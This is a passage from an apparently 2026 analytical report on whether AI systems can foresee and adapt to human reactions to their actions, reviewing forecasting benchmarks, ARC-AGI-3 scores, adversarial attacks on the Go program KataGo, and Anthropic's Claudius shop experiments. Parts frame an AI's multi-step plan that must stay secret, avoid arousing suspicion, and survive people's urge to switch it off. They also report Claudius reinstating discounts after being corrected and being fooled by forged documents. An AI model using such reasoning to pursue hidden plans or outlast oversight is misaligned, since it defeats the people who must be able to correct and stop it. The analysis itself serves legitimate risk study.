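Unlike the 2013 study, her review found no decline in accuracy as the horizon lengthened. The scoring rule may partly explain this, since it counts a ten-year forecast as correct if it is within three years and a thirty-year forecast if it is within nine. The exclusion of forecasts of less than ten years may also have affected the result. The finding therefore doesn't show that distant events are as easy to date as nearer ones, which matters to a planner who needs to know the year of a reaction.

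The best-known single set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that judges rated fewer than half of the innovations as good and timely forecasts. In computing and communications the figure was about 80%, far higher than in other fields. Those two fields had long, steady trends, which may be why forecasters did so well there. Mullins also used Kahn and Wiener's book, so this evidence partly overlaps with hers.

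Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their list, but Open Philanthropy estimates that about 45% came true. It adds that the wording was often vague and that nobody recorded how obvious each forecast had seemed at the time. Overconfidence on this scale would matter a great deal to a plan that relied on several forecasts. The chance that three independent forecasts all come true is about 78% when each is 92% likely, but only about 9% when each is 45% likely.

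### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance. Those who had just read that the British won gave it about 57%, even though Fischhoff had asked them to judge only from the rest of the account.

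The same effect may influence how we see the three cases. California's lawyers called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" in their lawsuit, but they wrote this after the attack and were trying to win a case. Fleming's warning reads like a description of modern drug resistance mainly because we supply the details he left out.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Writers remember Fleming's warning because it came true and Ehrlich's because it failed so badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts succeed. Comparing the events of 2026 with earlier proposals has a similar weakness, because researchers have proposed so many responses to AI that almost anything a government does will match one of them. A fair count would include the proposals that governments did not adopt. In 2023, for example, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI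 models, but the 2026 accord contains no licences.

Systematic reviews avoid much of this but introduce their own selection bias. Mullins accepted only forecasts with a clear time frame and excluded those that used words such as "perhaps". Fleming's warning would not have qualified, because it used the phrase "may come" and gave no date, while Ehrlich's named a decade. Her team could not check 43% of the forecasts that qualified, partly because information was missing. Open Philanthropy points out that governments may stop measuring something after a forecast about it is made. A change that makes an old category obsolete can therefore remove the evidence needed to score a forecast about that category. As a result, these reviews may miss the cases in which novelty mattered most.

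A better test would ask people to list possible reactions before they happen, forecast how likely each is, and estimate the chance that something not on the list will occur. Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as success. Tetlock and colleagues propose such contests between rival schools of thought, with the participants' reputations at stake, because each side can now explain away almost any result.

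## How well AI systems predict human reactions

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters, at least a few months ahead. There is less evidence on how well they predict people's responses to a particular action, and very little on how well they predict responses to their own actions.

### Forecasting tournaments

The newest direct comparison comes from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome a 50% chance, a gap of 0.26 points would mean the bots gave it 49.9%. A gap of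 20 points, as in the second quarter of 2025, would mean they gave it 41%.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. But on 5 September an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The two results may differ because the people who enter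 the Cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares AI's recent tournament successes to exhibition results.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people who have unusually accurate forecasting records. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from databases, such as records of share prices. Epoch AI notes that the systems can't have seen the answers in training, because nobody knows the outcomes when the systems make their forecasts. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.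 The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on the market questions.

However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the Institute had to compare the two groups on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the Institute also says that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

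In *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis published under a pseudonym, Dominus (2026) asks how much information the forecasters add to the market price. ForecastBench usually shows them this price, which is a crowd's estimate of the probability, and scores them on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. The scores for market questions in August 2026 were as follows.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Somebody who always says 50% | 50 |
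| ForecastBench's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Somebody who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the basic models predicted barely better than someone who knew nothing. They couldn't search the news, so a better-equipped system would probably lose less accuracy without the price. But after correcting for the number of tests he ran, Dominus found that none of the 527 entries demonstrably beat the price it was shown. A system about to do something unprecedented would have no market price to start from, because nobody would have traded on how people will react.

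The questions scored so far also cover only short periods. The Cup covered four months. ForecastBench asks about dates up to ten years away, but it began in 2024, so nobody can score its longest forecasts yet. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known answers tend to be those covering the shortest periods.

More importantly, as in Tetlock and colleagues' long-range study, somebody had already written down every question. One question in the Cup was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Such a restriction would be a reaction to the growth of AI, and a good forecast of it would be useful to an AI company, but the entrants didn't have to think of it themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute values market questions partly because they require judgment about "novel, one-off events".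 Such an event may be new to the world, but forecasters don't have to imagine it because the question describes it. These tests therefore measure how well an AI system could judge the odds of the regulator's possible rules in the earlier example, but they can't measure whether it would have thought of the sellers' new arrangement.

### Forecasts that depend on what somebody does

An agent choosing between actions needs to know what each of them would cause, and ordinary records can mislead it. Suppose they show that prices rose in 60% of the months when large buyers switched to small suppliers, and in only 30% of other months. The buying agent might conclude that switching pushes prices up. But suppose that prices rise 80% of the time during a shortage and 20% of the time otherwise, whatever buyers do. If two thirds of the switches happened during shortages, and only a sixth of the other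 months had a shortage, the records would show exactly the same figures:

- after a switch: 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%
- without a switch: 1/6 × 80% + 5/6 × 20% = 30%

Switching would have no effect on prices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, makes the same point about elections and the economy. It suggests that AI could deal with the problem by forecasting every combination of the relevant variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, more than a person could forecast but manageable for a machine. The approach works only if the shortage is one of the variables included.

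About a year earlier, the Institute had found that AI systems were significantly less accurate on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. The experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. They are now running tests in Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

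### Predicting the results of experiments

Social scientists also separate causes from coincidences by dividing people at random into groups and treating the groups differently. A model that predicts the result of such an experiment is therefore predicting what the treatment causes.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. They described an imaginary participant to GPT-4, showed it the text one group had seen, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this with many imaginary participants for each group and took the difference between the groups' average answers as the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as the forecasts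 of the people the researchers asked.

GPT-4 might have read about some of the experiments in training, a problem known as leakage. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis by Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in forecasting error when models only simulated ignorance of the outcome. As a better check, Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at experiments whose results were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, and found a correlation of 0.90. Memory of the results therefore can't explain most of GPT-4's success.

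Predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still be far off in size. If two messages raise support for a policy by 2 and 4 points, predictions of 4 and 8 points correlate perfectly with the true effects but are twice as large. GPT-4 tended to exaggerate effects. It was also much less accurate on a second set of very large studies that compared many similar treatments. Some of these studies measured what people did, not just what they said. An agent might get a useful prediction of which of two announcements will annoy its suppliers more, but it shouldn't rely on the predicted amount.

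The experiments were also new only in a limited sense, because unpublished studies of how Americans respond to a political message resemble thousands of published ones. The participants chose from answers a researcher had written, so they could not invent a response, and they gained nothing by acting against the model's predictions.

Marcel Binz and colleagues tested newer settings using Centaur, a language model they trained further on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Their 2025 paper in *Nature* reports that, in nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or offered three options where the training data had two. But it was usually given a person's earlier choices in the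 same task before predicting the next one. For the buying agent, this is like predicting a seller's tenth offer after seeing nine, which is easier than predicting the seller's reaction to something that has never happened before.

Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some of them with an order to give one fixed answer. A person would obey, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people made under the original instructions. If it relies on patterns in past sequences of choices, it may fail when the rules change, as they do when somebody finds a new way to react.

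People are harder to predict when they are trying to outguess each other. In a game devised by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. In the original experiment, 6% of people asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. The best request against such players is 17, which earns 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 on average.

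In a 2025 study, Yuan Gao and colleagues gave this game to language models, and most of the models asked for 19 or 20. Suppose a planner used them as stand-ins for people and concluded that an opponent would ask for 19. It would ask for 18 and expect to earn 38, but against the real players it would earn only 18 + 0.12 × 20 = 20.4 on average. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the planner's mistake was to assume that people reason as the model does, and any system could make that mistake, however capable it is.

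### Predicting an opponent's next move

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival states in a simulated nuclear crisis. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each model forecast its rival's move, and then both chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Every option had a value between −95 and 1,000 that the models couldn't see, and Payne measured how far each forecast was from the rival's actual move.

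| Model making the forecast | Average error | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

The scale makes these figures hard to interpret. A formal diplomatic protest is worth 3 points and a border incursion 50, so a model that forecast a protest when an incursion followed would be within 50 points. Two threats of nuclear attack, scored at 850 and 950, would be further apart. The scores also aren't compared with a simple baseline, such as always predicting that the rival will repeat its last move, which might do quite well too when the rival is consistent.

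The largest errors came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2's most extreme move was typically worth 900 points in those games and 175 in games without a deadline. In one game it had acted with restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack, worth 100, and GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, worth 725. A random accident, which the simulation sometimes adds, then raised the move to 1,000, so even a perfect forecast of GPT-5.2's choice would have been 275 points too low.

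In another game, Gemini wrote that its rival's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat. It gave too little weight to a danger it had already identified, much as Ehrlich did with the new crops. None of these surprises was a novelty, because all 30 moves were on the list from the start and both sides knew about the deadline.

The models made more than 600 moves and never chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. A forecaster who ruled out all eight would have been right every time, which is an example of omissive predictability. This pattern may not carry over to human leaders, who do make concessions.

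The study doesn't show how well AI predicts people, because every rival was another AI model, sometimes a copy of the one making the forecast. It also tests only part of what a planner needs, because each model forecast one move by its rival rather than the rival's response to every option the model was considering.

In an earlier war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models' choices with those of teams drawn from 214 national-security specialists. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario easily swayed them. The models' decisions barely changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

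Lamparth and colleagues compared what models and humans would do, not how well either could forecast the other. Their results suggest that a model that assumed human opponents would choose as it did would have overestimated their aggression. But the models were from 2024 or earlier, and a model can sometimes predict behaviour that it wouldn't choose itself. To settle the question, researchers could ask current models and human experts to forecast the same human team's next move, which neither study did.

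### Customers who found out how the shopkeeper worked

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through written messages, so customers' reactions to its decisions affected the shop's results. It began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

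The customers soon discovered they could talk Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. At that discount, it would lose money on any item it had marked up by less than a third. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it brought them back within days. Another employee asked, partly as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid.

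In a second round, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models, had better records of its costs, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as its chief executive. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared, and Anthropic gave much of the credit to the new procedures. The chief executive agent helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Customers also kept finding weaknesses, and at one point persuaded Claudius that a new chief executive had been elected.

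A version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom did much worse. Reporters persuaded the agent to set its prices to zero and give away a games console. Anthropic then added an AI chief executive there too. A reporter produced forged documents saying the board had removed the chief executive from power, and the agents accepted them. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Some of these people were testing the agent for fun and risked nothing, so ordinary customers would probably have done less damage. There were also only a few shops, all using models that Anthropic has since replaced. But the customers' methods, such as asking for discounts and forging documents, were mostly familiar. A model asked in advance to list ways of cheating a shopkeeper could surely have named both. Claudius lost money because it didn't apply what it knew, or didn't keep to a correction after someone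 explained the problem. The procedures helped because they limited the damage from a bad decision even when Claudius had not foreseen the trick.

Nobody asked Claudius to forecast its customers' behaviour before the shop opened, so its losses don't show how much it could have foreseen. They also don't show that a better forecast would have helped, since Claudius might not have acted on that either.

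### Three skills and a missing test

Forecasting events that somebody else has listed is easy to confuse with forecasting reactions to one's own acts, but they are different skills. Tournaments have tested the first on thousands of questions, and the best AI systems are now close to the best people over short periods. The second has been tested only in part. Hewitt and colleagues measured reactions to what researchers did, and Payne measured forecasts of what rival models would do next. The shop studies recorded real reactions to an agent's own conduct but didn't score any forecasts.

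No one appears to have properly tested whether AI systems can list possibilities that nobody has named. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that the most advanced models can now write their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the answers. That is close to the untested skill, but a company's description of its own product is weak evidence, and a system could write many questions and still omit the one that turns out to matter.

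The listing test suggested earlier for human forecasters would also suit AI systems. Researchers could draw 40 ordinary changes at random from public notices, all announced but not yet made, such as a new fare system or a shop's new returns policy. For each change, an AI system would list up to 30 reactions with their probabilities and estimate the chance that it had missed an important one. The researchers would keep the lists sealed so that the predictions couldn't influence anyone.

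A year later, people who had not seen the lists would record the reactions that made a practical difference. Separate judges would then match these reactions to the lists. An entry should count as a match only if preparing for it would also have prepared someone for what happened. This is close to Li and colleagues' rule for deciding when a failure is new. Without such a rule, a system could score well with entries as vague as "some people will object."

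Even with that rule, the judges might be generous. To check, they could also match each list to the reactions from a different case. Suppose the lists covered 150 of 200 important reactions (75%) when matched to their own cases, and 110 (55%) when matched to different ones. Most of the apparent foresight would then have come from entries that fit almost any change, and only the remaining 20 percentage points would reflect an understanding of the particular case.

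The system's estimates of the chance that its list missed an important reaction need to be scored separately. If those estimates averaged 20%, but an important unlisted reaction occurred in 24 of the 40 cases (60%), the system was badly overconfident about its lists. A planner relying on it would keep too little in reserve for surprises. A system that missed just as many reactions but put the chance near 60% would be much safer to plan with.

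The researchers should give the same task to human specialists and to some of the people the change will affect. They should also vary how long the AI system may reason. *Free Energy Heuristics* found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on questions without reliable probabilities, although the effect was uncertain in the two most advanced of the seven models tested. Answering those questions didn't involve listing possibilities, so extra time might still help here.

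To include the system's own actions in the test, researchers could open several small shops like Claudius's, each run by an AI agent, and have every agent list beforehand what its customers might try. Half of the agents, chosen at random, would have to write a response to each item on their list and follow it. If those agents lost at least as much money as the others, the lists would have been of little use, even if they had predicted many of the customers' tricks.

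If the AI missed a reaction that a specialist listed, that would show a weakness in that system. If no specialist listed it either, that would be some evidence of a more general limit, though a later system might still have thought of it. Repeating the test with each new generation of models, always on changes that had not yet happened, would show whether the share of missed reactions was still falling.

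## Whether fast adaptation can replace foresight

A system that failed to list a reaction in advance may still notice it and change course in time. People who believe in unforeseeable novelty base their argument on this ability, which the survival model represents by *r*. During 2026, AI systems became far better at this in games designed to measure it, but the rules of those games don't change in response to a player's success.

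### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, introduced these games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). All 135 were written for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by acting. Later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set.

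The score measures how few actions the player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the level is worth

(h / a)², with a small bonus for beating the human.

A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 25%. The testers stop a system once it has taken about five times as many actions as the person, when finishing the level would score only 4%. The best score at release was 0.5%, so even the leading model finished very few levels.

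The foundation says humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The average person did less well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that human testers would have averaged 48% on the 25 public games.

AI scores rose quickly on the non-public games that the foundation uses to compare models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the mid-year figures, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September figures. The December figures come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

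| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

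OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests in September found a similar effect. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the provider's harness, far more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard one.

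As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes two harnesses. The rise on a single harness, from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, is still very large. The gap between harnesses also means that *r* depends on more than the model. Whoever runs a system can make it slower to adapt by letting it remember less.

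On the provider's harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems learned to finish the games. In a separate set-up that let Astra run code, it played a maze game by writing separate programs for finding its way, combat and the guards' patrols. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Polhill and colleagues recommended the same kind of check for noticing when old rules stop working.

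### Games that stay the same and games that don't

ARC Prize claimed in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that its games make the same demands as real tasks, including novelty and adaptation. After Astra's success, the foundation said more cautiously that games with fixed rules and definite goals do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

Several of the differences make adaptation easier in the games. The game waits while the player thinks. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one observation can be enough to learn a rule. A wrong move usually uses up one action, and the player can often undo it. The designers also made sure every game has a solution. By contrast, if the buying agent works out how the sellers' new arrangement operates, the sellers have a reason to change it again.

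Faisal reports that the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will require systems to come up with new ideas. That would test whether AI can invent, which matters for foreseeing other people's inventions, but it may not test the further difficulty of facing an opponent who invents in response to the player.

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, proposed games that come closer. The rules, rewards and even the possible moves can change abruptly at any point. Rooks might start moving like bishops in the middle of a chess game, or a backgammon player might have to play draughts with the remaining pieces. The player doesn't know which games are possible, so the paper's "Knightian uncertainty" includes what this report calls unawareness.

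They proposed testing AI systems on tasks similar to their training and then on unrelated ones. A system trained on chess would first play variants, such as chess with shuffled starting positions, and then a different game, such as poker. In both cases it would get five or ten demonstration games and no description of the rules. They reported no results for this test. They also argued in 2024 that AI systems learn patterns too specific to carry over to new situations. Astra's success with unfamiliar games now makes that general claim harder to defend.

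The timing of a change matters in such games. A player who sees an opponent's rook move diagonally knows at once that a rule has changed, and may still lose the queen on that same move. But the experimenter picks the new rule without regard to who is winning, while somebody trying to stop a plan would pick the rule that hurts the planner most and introduce it at the worst moment.

### Go programs that kept losing

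The best evidence on opponents who search for weaknesses comes from the board game Go. The program KataGo plays far better than any human professional. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat it.

In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's own groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. A human opponent would have seen the danger many moves earlier. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and such rings had hardly ever come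 up in those games.

Its developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training a new attacker against each improved version of the program.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that show the trick | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
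| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against attacks the researchers already knew, but none withstood a new attacker. Most of the attacks that reliably succeeded were variations on the original ring, so the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect, in a game whose rules never change, and still lost most of the time. This counts against coarse foresight as well as adaptation, because knowing the kind of attack did not give them a general remedy. KataGo's training has continued since then, but nobody can call a later version safe until a new attacker trained against it fails to beat it.

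Samothrakis and colleagues attribute such defeats partly to programs memorising positions instead of learning general ideas. Another cause is that KataGo cannot learn during a game, and it could lose to the same trick a thousand times in a row without changing how it plays. The win rates therefore measure how well developers patched the program between versions. A system that remembers its defeats, as Astra remembers its moves, might recover sooner, but nobody has shown that it would.

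The attackers could also practise against an exact copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, which opponents of a real plan may be unable to do. But if a company publishes the AI system behind the plan, or sells access to it, anyone can look for its weaknesses in advance. The same is true of defensive AI, such as a program that screens transactions for fraud, so the Go results are also a warning to people who rely on such programs.

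### When learning afterwards is soon enough

Adaptation can save a plan only if the system notices the change, learns enough before the damage is irreversible, and can run the trials it needs. All three conditions largely hold in ARC-AGI-3.

How soon a system notices a change depends on how large the change is and how often the system gets new observations. Suppose sellers normally refuse 10% of the buying agent's offers, and a new arrangement raises this to 20%. An alarm that goes off at 17 refusals in 100 offers would catch the change about 81% of the time, and would go off about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. If refusals rose only to 11%, an equally reliable alarm would need nearly 8,000 offers. An agent that makes 1,000 offers a day would notice the larger change within hours and the smaller one in about eight days, but an agent that signs one contract a year would notice neither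 in time.

This calculation assumes that the change leaves traces. Sellers who are secretly planning to leave the market together may accept offers as usual until the day they go. More data about their ordinary behaviour would not reveal the plan, and a clever opponent will prefer reactions that give no warning.

A system adapts only if it notices a problem in time, finds a suitable response and keeps to it. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, agreed that its discounts were losing money but brought them back within days. If each of the three steps has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, *r* is only about 0.73.

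Software agents can go through this cycle much faster than institutions. The break-in at Hugging Face took three days, while the companies that signed the White House accord had four months to agree on minimum standards. But institutions can act without first writing a rule. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models within five days of the 20 September incident. Being able to revise its plan in seconds doesn't help a system if people's first reaction is to switch it off. It also helps little when the system has to wait months for people to respond, for example when sellers revise their prices once a quarter.

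Whether an AI system can rely on trial and error depends on whether its plan can survive mistakes. Claudius's shop lost a few hundred dollars but stayed open, so Claudius had many chances to learn. If a plan has to stay secret, the first visible mistake may end it, leaving no chance to adapt.

### Defenders who adapt with AI's help

People who react to an AI system can use AI too, as they already do in computer security. Mozilla, which makes the web browser Firefox, spent 2026 using successive versions of Anthropic's Claude to find flaws in it. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026) that each round left fewer and subtler flaws. The newest model still roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber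 Model* reports that a rival OpenAI model found 81 serious, previously unknown Firefox flaws in testing.

These reports don't settle whether defenders are ahead. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once it is repaired, but the results suggest that each new model can find flaws the previous one missed. Much therefore depends on who gets the new model first. OpenAI limited its model to approved security customers, which gives defenders a head start for as long as attackers have nothing comparable. Software is also a favourable case, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, while a legislature or a hospital can't change its procedures that quickly.

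In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policy on catastrophic risks should rest mainly on resilience. This means taking steps now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong later, without having to know what it will be. Hospitals that keep paper procedures for a computer failure, for example, are ready whether the cause is an accident, an attack or something nobody has thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures based on the belief that nobody could control superintelligent AI would make matters worse. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, but they don't want safety to depend on prediction.

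Their argument assumes there will be enough time. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, put the transformative effects of AI decades away and describe preparation for catastrophic risks as unfinished but on track. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It adds that the policy conclusions may still be right because defences have to keep pace with attackers.

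The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores doesn't directly support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do in a test from how quickly businesses and governments adopt it, and their estimate of decades is for adoption. But ARC Prize, which built the test, made a mistaken forecast about action efficiency. It misjudged how soon AI would learn faster than humans, so governments should not assume they will have plenty of warning.

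Resilience is worth having on either view, although it protects people less if change is fast. A hospital has to train its staff to work without computers before the computers fail, which takes years and money. Resilience also can't repair irreversible harm. Even this form of adaptation requires some foresight, because a government has to decide which services people could not do without.

### Foresight makes adaptation cheaper

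A system that has foreseen the kind of reaction it will meet needs fewer observations to work out the details. Suppose the buying agent sees that sellers are behaving strangely and has four possible explanations. If each question it asks a seller rules out half of the remaining explanations, two questions are enough. With 1,024 possible explanations, it would need ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the true explanation isn't on the list, the answers will eventually contradict every entry. The agent then detects that it faces something new, but has to start again.

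The difference matters when questions are risky. If each question has a 5% chance of making the sellers suspicious, the agent avoids suspicion about 90% of the time with two questions (0.95²) but only about 60% of the time with ten (0.95¹⁰). Coarse foresight can therefore raise *r* even when it doesn't predict the reaction, and it helps most when a mistake would end the plan.

ARC-AGI-3 also depends on expectations of this kind. Its designers restricted the games to ideas that people have from early childhood: objects persist and collide, some things are inside others, and some pursue goals. A player who sees a shape approaching can guess that it is chasing them and test the guess with one move. The games are new but made of familiar parts. A reaction with no familiar parts would take longer to learn.

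A system that adapts without foresight can also miss better options. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models firms that leave all strategy to AI agents. Each agent has an enormous catalogue of business models, picks the one it expects to be most profitable, and learns only about that one. Over time its predictions about its own choices become almost perfect, and it stops trying new ones long before it has exhausted the catalogue, even if better ones remain. For example, an agent might keep to monthly contracts, which earn 10% as it predicts, because it wrongly believes that long contracts would earn 6%. It would never discover that long contracts would have earned 14%.

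The same holds for a plan that begins with ordinary business and ends in an unprecedented step, because years of correct predictions are little evidence of how the world will react to that step. In the model, human managers restart the learning by adding a business model missing from the catalogue. But it is an assumption of the model that people can see when a catalogue is incomplete and AI agents can't, so the model is no evidence that AI lacks this ability. An agent with an entry for "something else", like the one Karni and Vierø describe, would at least know that its list might be too short.

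### What to assume about *r*

In the survival model, a 50-step plan with a 6% chance of a novelty at each step needs the following values of *r* for each share *f* of novelties that would wreck the plan.

| Share of novelties that would wreck the plan (*f*) | *r* needed for an even chance | *r* needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.65 |

Astra's 99.9% can't substitute for *r*, because it measures efficiency in games that allow mistakes. It does make a high *r* plausible for reactions that are visible, follow stable rules and leave time to try again. But the improved Go programs won only 9% to 22% of their games against opponents who could practise on a fixed copy of them. If a reaction stops the plan before the system notices, *r* is zero however well the system learns.

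A real plan would meet a mixture. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70% of novelties are of the easy kind with an *r* of 0.98, that 20% come from practised opponents with an *r* of 0.2, and that 10% are final when they arrive. The overall *r* is then

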